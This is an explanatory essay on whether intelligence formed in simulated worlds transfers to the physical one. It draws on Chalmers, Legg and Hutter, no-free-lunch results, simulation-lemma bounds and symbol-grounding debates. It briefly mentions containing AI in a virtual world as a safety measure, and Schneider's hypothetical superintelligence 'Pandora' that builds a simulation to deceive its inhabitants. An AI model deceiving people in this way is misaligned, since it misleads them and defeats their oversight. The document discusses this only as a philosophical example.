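# Whether intelligence can transfer between incompatible environments, and whether superintelligence could only arise in the physical world

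## The question and the claims it contains

The main question is whether a mind or program that became capable in one world would stay capable in another where the senses, available actions or laws of nature differ. A related question is whether superintelligence, roughly an intellect far beyond any human's, could form in a simulated world or only in the physical one.

The philosopher David Chalmers made a proposal in *The Singularity* (2010) that raises most of the problem. As a safety measure, he suggested that developers first create advanced AI inside a virtual world, where people could study the programs before giving them any direct access to our world. To save computing power, the virtual world could have relatively simple physics, while a separate process ran its inhabitants' minds. If the inhabitants turned out to be helpful, people could later connect them to "embodied processes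 within our world", possibly robots.

Suppose the virtual world had no friction, so that a pushed block slid until it hit something. A program that developed there now receives pictures of a kitchen from a robot's cameras and has to move a heavy arm with slow motors. When it pushes a cup, the cup soon stops instead of sliding on. Chalmers also noted that inhabitants of a virtual world who examined their own bodies would presumably find no brains, since the computing happens elsewhere, and would probably become Cartesian dualists, people who hold that mind and body are separate things. That belief worked well enough in the virtual world, but it could be a serious mistake in a robot that carries its own computer, because water or heat can damage the computer.

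Chalmers was discussing whether it would be safe to let such a program out, which is a separate question from whether it would be any good at anything once it was out.

### Environments, simulations and training

An agent is anything that senses and acts in a continuing loop. Its environment is everything it receives input from and acts on, together with the rules that determine how its actions change its next input. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotics and AI agents, uses nearly the same definition but counts the body as part of the agent, so a robot's arm belongs to the agent and a cup it picks up belongs to the environment. That works for a robot that keeps its body, but when a program moves to a new body, much of what is new to it is the body itself. It is therefore simpler here to treat a change of body as a change of environment.

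A simulation is an environment that a computer produces. Dong and colleagues distinguish physics simulators, which keep an explicit record of the state of the world, from learned world models, where the state is only implicit in a trained network. A world model is any internal or learned model that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to actions. An agent can contain one or train inside one. *Seven Sources of Physical AI Capability Formation* (2026) uses a stricter test for a surrogate world, requiring it to respond to what the agent does, which rules out a fixed set of artificial images.

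Some simulations represent a particular physical situation, such as a warehouse floor, while others have their own laws and don't represent one. With the first kind, engineers use the term "reality gap" for the differences between the simulator and the physical situation that affect the trained system. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) generally defends simulators and argues that the error is "forgetting which uncertainties the simulator removed".

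In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, the environment returns a new observation and sometimes a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. *The limits of machine intelligence*, by Shevlin, Vold and colleagues, describes how AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned by playing millions of games against itself.

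Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, adjusting a large neural network until it predicts the next or missing word well. They then commonly train it further on human judgements of its answers. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, the report of a workshop on neuroscience and AI, that ordinary use does not change the network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training.

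AlphaGo's self-play had almost no connection to the physical world. A language model trained on text has indirect contact with it, because the people who wrote the text have experienced it. Synthetic pretraining removes even that indirect contact from the first stage of training, because the model starts on data generated by simple rules, with no human text or recordings of the world.

### How worlds differ and what might carry over

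Two environments can obey the same laws and still be incompatible because they give an agent different senses and actions. A simulator may provide the exact coordinates of every object, while a robot gets a grid of pixels from a camera and must work out where the objects are. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, observe that moving a human to the deep sea, the Earth's crust or interstellar space would defeat almost all of that person's plans. Physics is the same in all those places, but humans have the wrong equipment for them, much as they do for talking to dolphins by echolocation.

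Incompatibility of laws goes further, because the same action has different results in each world. The frictionless world is a mild example. The philosopher Susan Schneider, in *Illusory world skepticism*, imagines an extreme one, in which a superintelligent AI named Pandora builds a simulation with laws nothing like the actual ones in order to deceive its inhabitants. Worlds with different laws may still have much in common. Objects may persist when nobody looks at them, causes may come before effects, and two blocks plus two blocks may make four.

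Two worlds could also have no useful structure in common, so that no regularity in one helps predict or control the other. This is hard to picture and may be hard to build, because a designer who has only lived in one universe will probably put some of its patterns into the next. Chalmers remarks that inhabitants of a virtual world could draw some inferences from the fact that humans designed it. The case matters mostly as a limit, where there would be nothing useful to transfer.

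Transfer means that an agent performs or learns better in one environment because of what it learned in another. The agent could carry over a specific skill, knowledge of how a world works, or the ability to learn, and it can carry over one of these without the others.

A skill ties particular inputs to particular actions, which makes it fragile. Shevlin and colleagues noted in 2019 that AlphaGo could not apply its skill to anything outside Go. But skills sometimes transfer to a new environment when the move is well prepared. *Seven Sources of Physical AI Capability Formation* gives the example of ANYmal, a four-legged robot that walked, ran and recovered from falls in the real world using control programs trained in a physics simulator.

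Knowledge of how a world works depends less on having a particular body. An agent that knows unsupported objects fall can use that fact with a gripper, a camera or a pencil. Carnegie Mellon University reports that AI models trained on a physics simulation in its Sim2Reason project can solve complex written physics problems, including Olympiad problems. The simulation and the written problems have very different inputs and outputs but follow the same physical laws.

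An agent could keep its ability to learn even when its beliefs about the world are wrong. Every learner depends on inductive bias, the built-in or previously learned assumptions that let it generalise from limited data. The program from the frictionless world may have learned to look for simple rules and to change one thing at a time to see what happens. It would mispredict the cup's motion on the first push but might predict it correctly by the tenth. But if the two worlds had no structure in common, even these habits could mislead it, and a learner without them might do better.

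Whether intelligence appears to transfer depends heavily on when it is tested. Zero-shot transfer is a strict standard that requires success in the new environment without any further learning there. Shevlin and colleagues describe a competition that came close to this standard, the Animal-AI Olympics, in which agents explored a simulated playground with realistic physics and then faced problems from animal-cognition research that they had never practised. A program that fails on its first morning in a kitchen but copes by the afternoon has failed at zero-shot transfer, though it would be odd to say that its intelligence had not transferred.

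### The three claims

The failed-transfer claim is that an intelligence formed in an artificial world might not carry over to the real one. *To achieve AGI, we need new perspectives on intelligence* quotes the researcher Raghavachary as saying that an artificial mind needs a body to match its brain, with both designed for the specific kind of environment they will work in. Something like the failed-transfer claim follows from this position.

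The rich-simulation claim is that a sufficiently detailed simulated world could produce an intelligence that works in the real one. Chalmers's proposal relies on something close to this. *The leakproof singularity* (2009) reports that in a 2009 talk he considered direct programming, brain emulation, learning and simulated evolution as ways to extend intelligence, and said simulated evolution was "where my money is". *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) attributes a related view to the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Yonatan Bisk, who allow that a virtual body may be enough. Dong and colleagues base a research plan on the idea, in which an agent practises in increasingly realistic virtual worlds until it can work in the physical one without earlier experience there.

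The claim that superintelligence could arise only through contact with the physical world is much stronger. Raghavachary comes close to it, saying that "there is simply no substitute for direct experience", which an agent must acquire through a body. This claim is easily confused with the more common view that intelligence needs embodiment. Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, but their definition of an embodied system includes simulated ones, so their hypothesis allows for a mind that exists entirely within a computer.

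"Contact" also needs a definition. If reading what people wrote about the world counts, language models have had plenty of it, and the claim rules out only sealed-off minds like those in Chalmers's virtual world. If only a body's own senses and actions count, the claim also rules out minds formed on text. On a third reading, it is the makers of the simulation who need contact with the physical world. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* argues that accurate simulation requires a lot of real-world data, which is a reason to think somebody has to measure the physical world, though the mind in training might never encounter it directly.

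The ambiguity already affects how to interpret current systems. Dong and colleagues cite evaluations from 2026 in which the general-purpose models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 issued low-level commands directly to robots, with their weights fixed. This looks like transfer from text and software to bodies, though it is unclear how much transfer was required, because the evaluations do not establish whether the models' training included robotics data.

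### How the claims relate

The failed-transfer claim is only that an intelligence might not carry over, so one program that fails in a new environment is enough to establish it. The physical-only claim covers every possible superintelligence. Failures in crude simulators can't establish it, however many there are, because each may be due to something missing that a better simulator could include. Its defenders need an argument that physical contact supplies something no simulation could. Ma and Narayanan deny that it does. They treat the lack of richness in digital environments as a practical obstacle, but concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied form.

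The word "sufficiently" weakens the rich-simulation claim because it lets defenders blame any failure on missing detail, and then no result counts against the claim. To make it testable, they have to say beforehand which details matter (friction, sensor noise, other people) and how much of each is needed. The claim is also compatible with failed transfer, since programs from poor simulations could be helpless outside them even if programs from good simulations manage.

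A mind could be superhuman in its own environment and useless in ours, and whether it counts as superintelligent depends on the definition. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which requires a mind to outdo humans by a wide margin in "virtually all domains of interest". Chalmers requires it to be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Neither definition specifies where the mind must have formed, but Bostrom's leaves open whose interest counts. A program might outdo every human at everything its frictionless world offered, yet be unable to learn to pick up a cup. It would not be superintelligent if the domains are ours. If the domains of its own world count, it would be, and the claim that superintelligence could only arise in the physical world would be false even though transfer had failed completely.

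Such a mind might be intelligent even if it were useless in our world. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, whom Shevlin and colleagues quote, define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Chilson and Schwitzgebel adopt a similar definition and add that no finite entity could achieve every goal in every environment. They say it would be unfair to put a server with a language model in the desert without a power source and conclude that it lacked general intelligence. They also doubt that there is a neutral way to weigh all possible environments against one another. If they are right, "more intelligent" has no single meaning across worlds, and it is more useful to ask what a given mind can do in a given environment, and how soon.

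### Competence, understanding and consciousness

Competence depends on what a system achieves. For his argument, Chalmers measures intelligence this way, by behaviour and dispositions to behave, and sets aside whether anything goes on inside the system.

Understanding also requires that the system's words or internal states connect to the right things and keep doing so when circumstances change. Many writers think this takes sensory grounding, the connection of words or symbols to things through seeing, touching, acting and the like. Ma and Narayanan use "grounding" more broadly, for any consistent connection between symbols and a reality outside them, including a digital one. Writers often bring up the deafblind author Helen Keller in this debate, and Philosophy Now's *Whats Stopping Us Achieving Artificial General Intelligence* mentions Blaise Agüera y Arcas's 2021 discussion of whether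 the successful teaching of deafblind children bears on what language alone can provide.

A system is conscious if it has any experience at all. Raghavachary conflates consciousness with intelligence, arguing that "experience cannot be digitally computed". Even if that is true, it doesn't settle whether a program trained in a simulation could load a dishwasher or find a new drug. Ma and Narayanan treat consciousness as a feature of human intelligence specifically, and allow that an uncaring algorithm could be intelligent. The three claims about transfer and superintelligence are about competence, and about understanding only to the extent that it shows in what a system can do.

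## What mathematics says about transfer between environments

One possible answer to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's doubt about weighing environments neutrally is to give simple environments more weight than complicated ones, as Legg and Hutter proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their measure of an agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

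The agent, π, is a rule that gives its next action based on everything it has seen and done so far. An environment, μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

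One of Legg and Hutter's sample environments has two actions, up and down, and gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous one. An agent that keeps no record of its last action can't exploit this, but one that remembers two steps can. The second agent can also exploit whatever the first could, so it scores higher. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores below both, because chess is a single complicated environment with a tiny weight in the score. Legg and Hutter also suspect that humans might not score especially high, since much of the human brain is specialised for input from human senses.

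V includes reward from the agent's first moment in an environment, while it is still learning, so an agent can fail at first and still score well. That makes Υ closer to a measure of the ability to learn than of zero-shot transfer. But Υ is a weighted sum over environments, so we can infer little from it about performance in any one of them. A kitchen has almost no weight because describing it takes a long program, so an agent could have a very high Υ and be hopeless in a kitchen.

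K is also uncomputable, and it depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter point out that switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small for reasonable languages. Still, a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of reference machine, which fixes the language, "highly nontrivial". Someone could pick a language in which the frictionless world is a one-line program. So the measure doesn't really answer Chilson and Schwitzgebel, because whoever chooses the language still chooses the weights.

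### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems concern learning and search without assumptions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a simple version by counting. Suppose a hidden rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range, and a learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. About 288 quintillion rules fit these observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. Most people would guess that 0 gives 0, but a cubic formula that also fits gives 9. If all rules are equally likely, the observations contain no information about what 0 gives, so no method of guessing beats chance. The same problem affects search. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) gives the example of a program that looks for the highest point by always climbing.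 On average, it would take as long as a program that always descends.

In a 2017 essay, the AI researcher François Chollet used the theorem to argue that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that intelligence makes sense only relative to a specific problem. He imagined a newly formed human brain in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the ocean. Human babies are born with reflexes and learning templates for a body with hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head. Chollet predicted that the brain would most likely fail to control its new body and would soon die (passage reprinted in the blog post *Wisdom Of The Week*, 2017).

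The psychologist Steven Pinker reaches a similar conclusion without the theorem. He defines intelligence roughly as using information to attain a goal in an environment, and notes that a basketball strategy can be smart under one league's rules and stupid under another's. No physical system starts with complete information about the laws of its world. Pinker infers that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and expects better and better gadgets rather than one algorithm that is good at everything.

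Used this way, the theorem would also rule out learning within a single environment. If it described our situation, a cook's experience on Monday would be worthless on Tuesday in the same kitchen, because the theorem averages over all possible worlds equally and in nearly all of them the past has no bearing on the future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) makes a similar point about the Moon. Evolution did not prepare humans for the Moon, but they can function there because it has enough in common with the Earth, down to the charge of the electron.

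Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) quantify the reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Fewer than one in 500,000 bit strings of a given length can be shortened by at least 20 bits, whereas the real datasets they examined compress well. They also converted tables of data, such as airline delays, into images and used them to train networks designed for photographs. The networks still generalised, which suggests that their inductive bias suits far more than photographs.

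In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet accepted the main point, writing that the theorem assumes a uniform distribution of problems and that the tasks relevant to our universe don't fit it. He instead defended his view of humans by analogy with physical fitness. Bodies that evolved for running on the savanna can also swim across lakes and climb Everest, but they would be useless on Venus. The same may well be true of minds, but the theorem doesn't help determine how far human abilities extend. Pinker's argument has a different gap. Even if each strategy suits only some environments, one learner might find good strategies in many of them, as a basketball coach can by reading the other league's rulebook.

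### Regular worlds with different regularities

Simulated worlds are regular too, since a program of limited length generates them. So the theorem in its pure form doesn't apply to a move from the frictionless world to a kitchen. But two regular worlds can have different regularities, and the failed-transfer claim requires only that.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the no-free-lunch result also applies to learning how to learn. If every sequence of worlds is equally likely, a learner that has mastered a thousand worlds knows nothing about the next one. They illustrate this with a toy version of evolution, in which each creature follows one fixed rule and dies if the rule gives a wrong answer. If the population starts with every possible rule in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days of tests pass the fourth day's test only as often as chance would predict. A learner therefore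 needs some bias from the start, and experience can't justify that bias.

Ebtekar and colleagues favour a bias toward short programs. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, treats every possible program as a candidate explanation and gives shorter ones more weight. Its total loss exceeds that of any rival predictor by at most roughly the number of bits needed to write the rival down, so having to learn about friction would add only a limited amount to its loss. They also show that extra background information, relevant or not, can raise its loss by no more than a fixed amount. Long experience of a misleading world would therefore do this ideal learner hardly any lasting harm. However, no computer can run Solomonoff induction, and they describe the evidence that modern AI systems approximate it as preliminary.

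Ordinary learners can lose much more. MIRI uses Laplace's rule, in which a learner that has seen M heads and N tails estimates the chance of heads on the next flip as (M+1)/(M+N+2). Suppose a learner has seen 72 heads in 98 flips, so that its estimate is 73%, and then moves to a world where the coin lands heads 7% of the time. After 100 typical flips of the new coin, its estimate is still 40%, while a complete beginner who saw the same flips would say about 8%. After 1,000 flips its estimate is down to 13%, whereas a learner whose estimate was fixed at 73% would never improve.

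MIRI suggests that the human motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, might resemble either the slow learner or the fixed one if it were placed in an octopus. Which one it resembles is an empirical question. MIRI also expects that people at a console could learn to operate an octopus-like robot through deliberate practice, as they learn to fly planes. But a slow learner only catches up if it survives long enough, and Chollet doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive more than a few days.

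### Shuffled controls and changed laws

Suppose a program has learned to find its way around a grid of 100 squares using four buttons, for up, down, left and right, and then somebody shuffles the buttons. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible arrangements, and on average only one button still does what it did before, so the program's zero-shot performance will probably be terrible. But if it can see where it is and knows that nothing else has changed, it only has to try three of the buttons, away from any walls, to work out what all four do. It can still use what it learned about where the walls and the goal are.

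Suppose instead that the buttons stay the same but the laws change, so that each press sends the program sliding until it hits a wall. Its map is still correct, but most of its old routes are useless. If the goal is in the middle of an open floor, the program may be unable to stop there, however intelligent it is. A program that already considered sliding possible could identify the new law in a press or two, while one that had never considered it might treat each slide as a fluke for a long time.

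The change could also have no pattern. If each of the 100 squares had its own random shuffle of the buttons, there would be 24^100 possible arrangements. The program would need three presses in every square, because nothing it learned in one would help in the next.

The difficulty of these cases depends on how many possibilities the learner has to tell apart, and whether the true one is among those it considers. Whether the senses or the laws change doesn't reliably predict the difficulty. Friction adds roughly one unknown number for each pair of surfaces, and a learner whose model of physics already includes friction could estimate that number from a few pushes. Switching from exact coordinates to camera pixels doesn't change the laws, but learning to interpret thousands of pixel values is much harder than working out how four buttons were shuffled.

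### The cost of a slightly wrong simulator

The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how much a policy's value can differ between a simulator and the world it models when the two have the same states and actions but slightly different laws. A policy is a fixed way of choosing actions. Let every reward be between 0 and 1, and let each step of delay multiply a reward's value by a discount factor γ. A policy's value is then at most 1 + γ + γ² + ..., or 1/(1−γ). Let δ be the largest error in the simulator's probabilities for the next state, measured by total variation, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one prediction into the other.

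Call the largest gap between the policy's values in the two worlds D, and suppose that the rewards themselves are the same. After one step, at most a share δ of the probability is in the wrong place. No state is worth more than 1/(1−γ), so this costs at most δ/(1−γ). From then on, the policy faces the same two worlds again, and the gap is at most D. All of this is one step in the future, so γ multiplies it:

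D ≤ γ × (δ/(1−γ) + D)

Moving the D terms to one side and dividing by 1−γ gives

D ≤ γδ/(1−γ)².

With γ = 0.99, the maximum value is 100. If the simulator is wrong by at most 0.001 per step, the formula limits the loss to 9.9. With an error of up to 0.01 per step, the limit rises to 99, so the formula guarantees almost nothing.

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) shows that the formula overestimates the worst-case loss, because it counts the same misplaced probability again at later steps. The exact worst-case loss is 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−δ)), which is 9.0 for an error of 0.001 and 49.7, or about half the maximum value, for an error of 0.01.

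This worst case occurs when a robot walks forever in the simulator, earning 1 point per step, but in reality has a 1% chance of falling at each step and never gets up once it falls. If it had a 50% chance of getting up at each step, it would lose only about 2 points out of 100 from the same error of 0.01. So the size of the simulator's error matters less than whether the agent can recover from its consequences.

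Training makes the problem worse because it selects the policy that does best in the simulator, and that policy may exploit the simulator's mistakes. Lobel and Parr show that such a policy can fall short of the best policy for the real world by up to twice the gap for a single policy. With γ = 0.99, that limit is 18.0 for an error of 0.001 and 99.5 for an error of 0.01, so the guarantee is nearly empty for the larger error.

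Total variation also ignores how close a wrong prediction is to the truth. If a simulator always puts the cup a millimetre from where it really ends up, every prediction is wrong and δ is 1, the worst possible value, though the error might make no difference to a robot. Lobel and Parr mention other measures that account for distance, and some that can compare worlds with entirely different sets of states. The basic lemma can't be applied to a program that moves from coordinate inputs to camera inputs until somebody specifies which states in one world correspond to which in the other.

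### New inputs and unknown physics

Shai Ben-David and colleagues, in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), deal with a simpler kind of transfer, in which a program learns to answer yes-or-no questions in one domain and then has to answer them in another. They proved that

error in the new domain ≤ error in the old domain + d + λ.

To find d, take any two of the rules the program could have learned, and compare how often they disagree with each other in the old domain and in the new one. The largest difference for any pair is d. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, old plus new, that any single rule achieves. If a program makes 2% errors on simulated pictures, d is 5% and λ is 3%, it will make at most 10% errors on real ones. (The full theorem adds an allowance for estimating these quantities from limited samples.)

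Engineers can estimate d from unlabelled pictures of both worlds, but they can't estimate λ this way because it depends on the right answers in the new world. A change in physical laws can raise λ without changing d. For example, a program might be shown pictures of blocks that somebody has just pushed across an open floor, and asked whether each block will still be moving in a minute. The pictures might look exactly alike in the frictionless world and in ours, so d would be 0. But the answer is always yes in the frictionless world and no in ours, so any rule's errors in the two worlds add up to 100%, and λ is therefore 100%. A program that had learned the frictionless answer would be wrong every time in our world, and the bound allows this.

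A program that could first watch a block slide could avoid this problem, because it could tell which world it was in. Chen, Hu and Jin (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, analyse training that relies on this. In domain randomisation, developers vary the simulator's properties at random. The paper models the simulator as a set of possible worlds, including the real one, with different values for properties such as friction. It proves that, under mild conditions, the resulting policy can do nearly as well as the best policy for the real world without any real-world training. It also finds that memory is important, because a policy that remembers what its earlier actions did can work out which world it is in and adjust, even after training has ended.

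The guarantee gets weaker as the set of candidate worlds gets bigger. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025), the bound grows in proportion to N³ log N, where N is the number of candidates, so going from 10 candidates to 100 makes it 2,000 times larger. The paper studies using recorded real-world data to concentrate training on the plausible candidates. This is sensible, but it means that training requires real data. The theorem also no longer applies if the real world isn't in the set, for example because the designers varied friction but didn't account for cables stretching.

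### What a capable agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent whose performance stays within a fixed distance of the best possible, across a large set of changes to its environment, must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment (a model of what causes what). For a perfect agent, the model is exact. This reverses the approach of the results so far, which start from two worlds and work out how well an agent could do.

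Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a related result in *General agents contain world models* (2025). It applies to agents that stay in one environment but can pursue many multi-step goals. These agents must have learned a world model, and an observer can recover it from their choices.

A tester can recover the agent's model by offering it a choice between bets. Suppose pushing a door opens it with some unknown probability. The tester gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press button A and then have the door open at most 30 times in 100 pushes, or press button B and then have the door open more than 30 times. The button it presses shows which outcome it treats as more likely. The tester then varies the threshold of 30 until the agent switches buttons, and the switching point gives roughly the probability that the agent is acting on. *General Agents Contain World Models,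 even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) reports that the error in the recovered model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for goals of depth n, so goals that need four times as much planning halve the error. The paper also extends the result to agents that can't see the whole state of their environment.

"World model" has a fairly modest meaning here. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) criticizes the use of the term for very different things and explains that a model only has to capture the properties relevant to its purpose. For example, an agent that pours tea needs to predict how the tea will behave but can ignore the wallpaper.

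These theorems imply that if the program from the frictionless world was good at a wide range of long tasks there, it must have had an accurate model of frictionless motion, which is why it mispredicts the cup. If it had instead coped with many different worlds, some slippery and some sticky, it would need a model in which friction can vary, and that model could be useful in a kitchen. A more precise version of the rich-simulation claim is therefore that variety in the causes that matter may help more than fine detail. Variety doesn't guarantee success, because the theorems show only that a capable agent must have a model. They don't establish how much training would produce such an agent, or whether its model would extend to a cause that never varied in training.

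### Simulators good enough to replace the physical world

All of this mathematics applies equally to physical and simulated environments, because it treats an environment as just a set of probabilities for what follows what. If a simulator matched the real probabilities exactly, with the same senses, actions and rewards, δ would be 0 and every policy would be worth the same in both. The physical-only claim would gain support if the physical world turned out not to be computable, but Legg and Hutter say there is currently no evidence that a computer could not in principle simulate the physical universe.

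Whether anyone could do it in practice is much less clear, because longer tasks require greater accuracy. By Lobel and Parr's formula, keeping a policy's worst-case loss to a tenth of the maximum requires an error of at most about 1 in 900 per step when the policy looks about 100 steps ahead (γ = 0.99). For 1,000 steps, the limit is about 1 in 9,000. A robot that receives 50 commands a second takes 1,000 steps in 20 seconds, and a superintelligence would presumably plan further ahead than that. Under the lemma's worst case, the simulator would therefore have to be far more accurate than any engineer could verify, though an agent that can correct its mistakes as it goes might manage with a much less accurate one.

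How much cruder a simulator can be than the real world depends on how large its errors are, whether the agent can recover from them, whether the real world is among the variations the agent trained on, and what inductive bias the agent brings. No theorem supplies these facts. A program in the frictionless world could not measure its simulator's errors from inside, because every object it had pushed would have kept sliding.

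## Thought experiments about minds without senses and minds in simulated worlds

The mathematics of transfer leaves out what an agent's thoughts are about. A program can find its way across a grid whether its symbols stand for squares, rooms or nothing. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone can think about the world without having sensed it. If sensing it is necessary, a mind formed without senses would have no real thoughts, and a mind with only simulated senses might arrive in our world unable to think about anything in it.

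### Harnad's dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the modern version of this debate its name. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) describes someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in other Chinese words. Each unfamiliar character leads only to more unfamiliar characters. A person who already speaks another language might eventually manage it by drawing on what they know about the world, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts. Harnad thinks someone with no first language never could, even with all of Chinese literature to read.

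Harnad was criticising the theory that the mind is a symbol system, which combines tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. The philosopher John Searle had attacked that theory in 1980 by imagining himself in a room, following a rulebook to answer Chinese questions with replies that Chinese speakers find sensible. Searle would still understand no Chinese, so he concluded that a computer following the same rules wouldn't either. Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that Searle's argument also covers neural networks, whereas Harnad was criticising only symbolic AI and hoped the problem could be solved.

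Harnad's solution is to connect a basic vocabulary directly to the senses. If that vocabulary is large enough, most words can get their meaning from other words. A neural network might learn which features of an image distinguish horses from anything it might confuse with them, and attach the name "horse" to those features. It could learn "stripes" in the same way. Somebody could then tell the system that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and it could recognise the first zebra it saw.

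Grounding the word "horse" may not require real horses. A program in a virtual world could learn to pick out simulated horses from simulated camera images, and a causal chain would run from the horse's data to the image to the word. Harnad would probably object, since he argues in *Language writ large* (2025) that any computer can run a given program, but that sensing and moving depend on the physical system that does them. A simulated eye is only more computation, so on his view it may ground nothing. He still denies that ChatGPT understands what it writes, and describes its verbal grounding as parasitic on the direct grounding that people get from their senses.

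In a footnote to the 1990 paper, Harnad writes that grounding is, strictly speaking, a problem only for people who want to model the mind. If ungrounded symbols could do everything engineers wanted from a machine, there would be no reason to demand that the symbols mean anything to it. But he suspects that grounding would improve performance, especially in robotics and machine vision.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

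In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller also make a claim about performance. They define meaning as a relation between a piece of language and something outside language, such as what the speaker intends to communicate. A system trained only on text gets only the language half of each pair, so, they argue, it can't learn the relation.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns to predict one islander's replies very accurately, and eventually it cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It handles small talk well. When the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one because it doesn't know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, but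 it still passes as the islander by replying, "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks the other islander, who has a few sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail here. When they typed a similar plea into GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it generated, "You're not going to get away with this!"

Gubelmann (2024) argues in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* that the octopus might only need to overhear different conversations. If it also listened for long enough to two islanders who were experts at fending off bears with sticks and talked about nothing else, it could give good advice without ever having seen a stick. Gubelmann also cites Sahlgren and Carlsson's observation that most people would be no help against a bear either, though nobody concludes that they don't understand English. Current language models can answer pleas like the islander's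 sensibly, so the bear example is a poor test.

Gubelmann uses the example to separate two problems. The engineering problem is that a system can't do some task because it lacks a connection to the world. The philosophical problem remains even if the system does every task perfectly. Bender and Koller mix the two in their story by presenting failure at a task as evidence of a lack of meaning.

Gomes and Shyam (2024), in *On eavesdropping octopuses and stochastic parrots*, argue that the octopus could even know things about the islands. Following the philosopher Alexander Bird, they hold that existing knowledge can be evidence for further knowledge, and can serve as well as direct experience. Nobody has seen the centre of the Earth, for example, but geologists know a lot about it. On this view, text carries knowledge because its writers had observed the world. This defence works only if a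 cable brings in that text. The sealed-off minds in Chalmers's virtual world could read what their neighbours had written, but would learn only about the virtual world.

The octopus also has senses, which makes it an odd stand-in for a language model. It has spent its life grabbing, squeezing and hiding from things, so it may guess from the way the islanders talk that a rope is something like a strand of kelp. It is a mind from an incompatible environment, trying to match strangers' words to things it already knows.

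### Pure thinkers

About a thousand years ago, the Persian philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina) gave the classic example of a mind that senses nothing. He imagined a man who comes into existence fully formed, floating in still air with his eyes covered and his limbs spread so that they don't touch. Avicenna had no doubt that the man would affirm his own existence, but not the existence of his limbs or anything outside him.

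Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, notes that the floating man still has the capacity to see and touch, even if he isn't using it. Chalmers wants to test the thesis that thinking requires having had the capacity to sense, and for that he needs a more extreme case. A "pure thinker" can think but has never been able to sense and has no mental imagery either. He counts something as sensing if it involves any one of three features, namely input from outside, sensory experience, or picture-like representation, and he includes the feeling of one's own body. (Helen Keller doesn't qualify, he points out, because she had several working senses.)

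Chalmers starts by imagining an AI system with no inputs or outputs that judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Such a system seems conceivable. He then relies on the principle that whatever seems conceivable is possible, unless there is a reason to reject either that it is conceivable or that its being conceivable shows it is possible. An opponent therefore has to give such a reason.

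The main way thinking could turn out to require senses is if it has a hidden essence that depends on them. Chemists discovered that water is H2O, so a clear liquid with a different composition isn't water, however much it resembles water. Scientists might similarly discover that all human thinking involves some process that depends on the senses. An AI system without senses would then be doing only something similar to thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that schminking would count as thinking, and that even if it didn't, it would be about as good.

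He then considers five theories that might supply such an essence. Each has a weak version about some thoughts and a strong version about all thoughts. He finds the weak versions much more plausible, but only a strong version would rule out pure thinkers.

- **Concept empiricism** holds that concepts consist partly of sensory experience or sensory representation. Chalmers accepts this for "red" but not for "two". Lawrence Barsalou and Jesse Prinz defend the strong version for humans, but even Barsalou allows that an AI system might have concepts that are not tied to any sense.
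- **Externalism** holds that what a thought is about depends partly on the thinker's surroundings. It is persuasive for "water", and also for people who use a word in whatever sense their community gives it. But a thinker who defers to nobody could apparently still think that two plus two is four.
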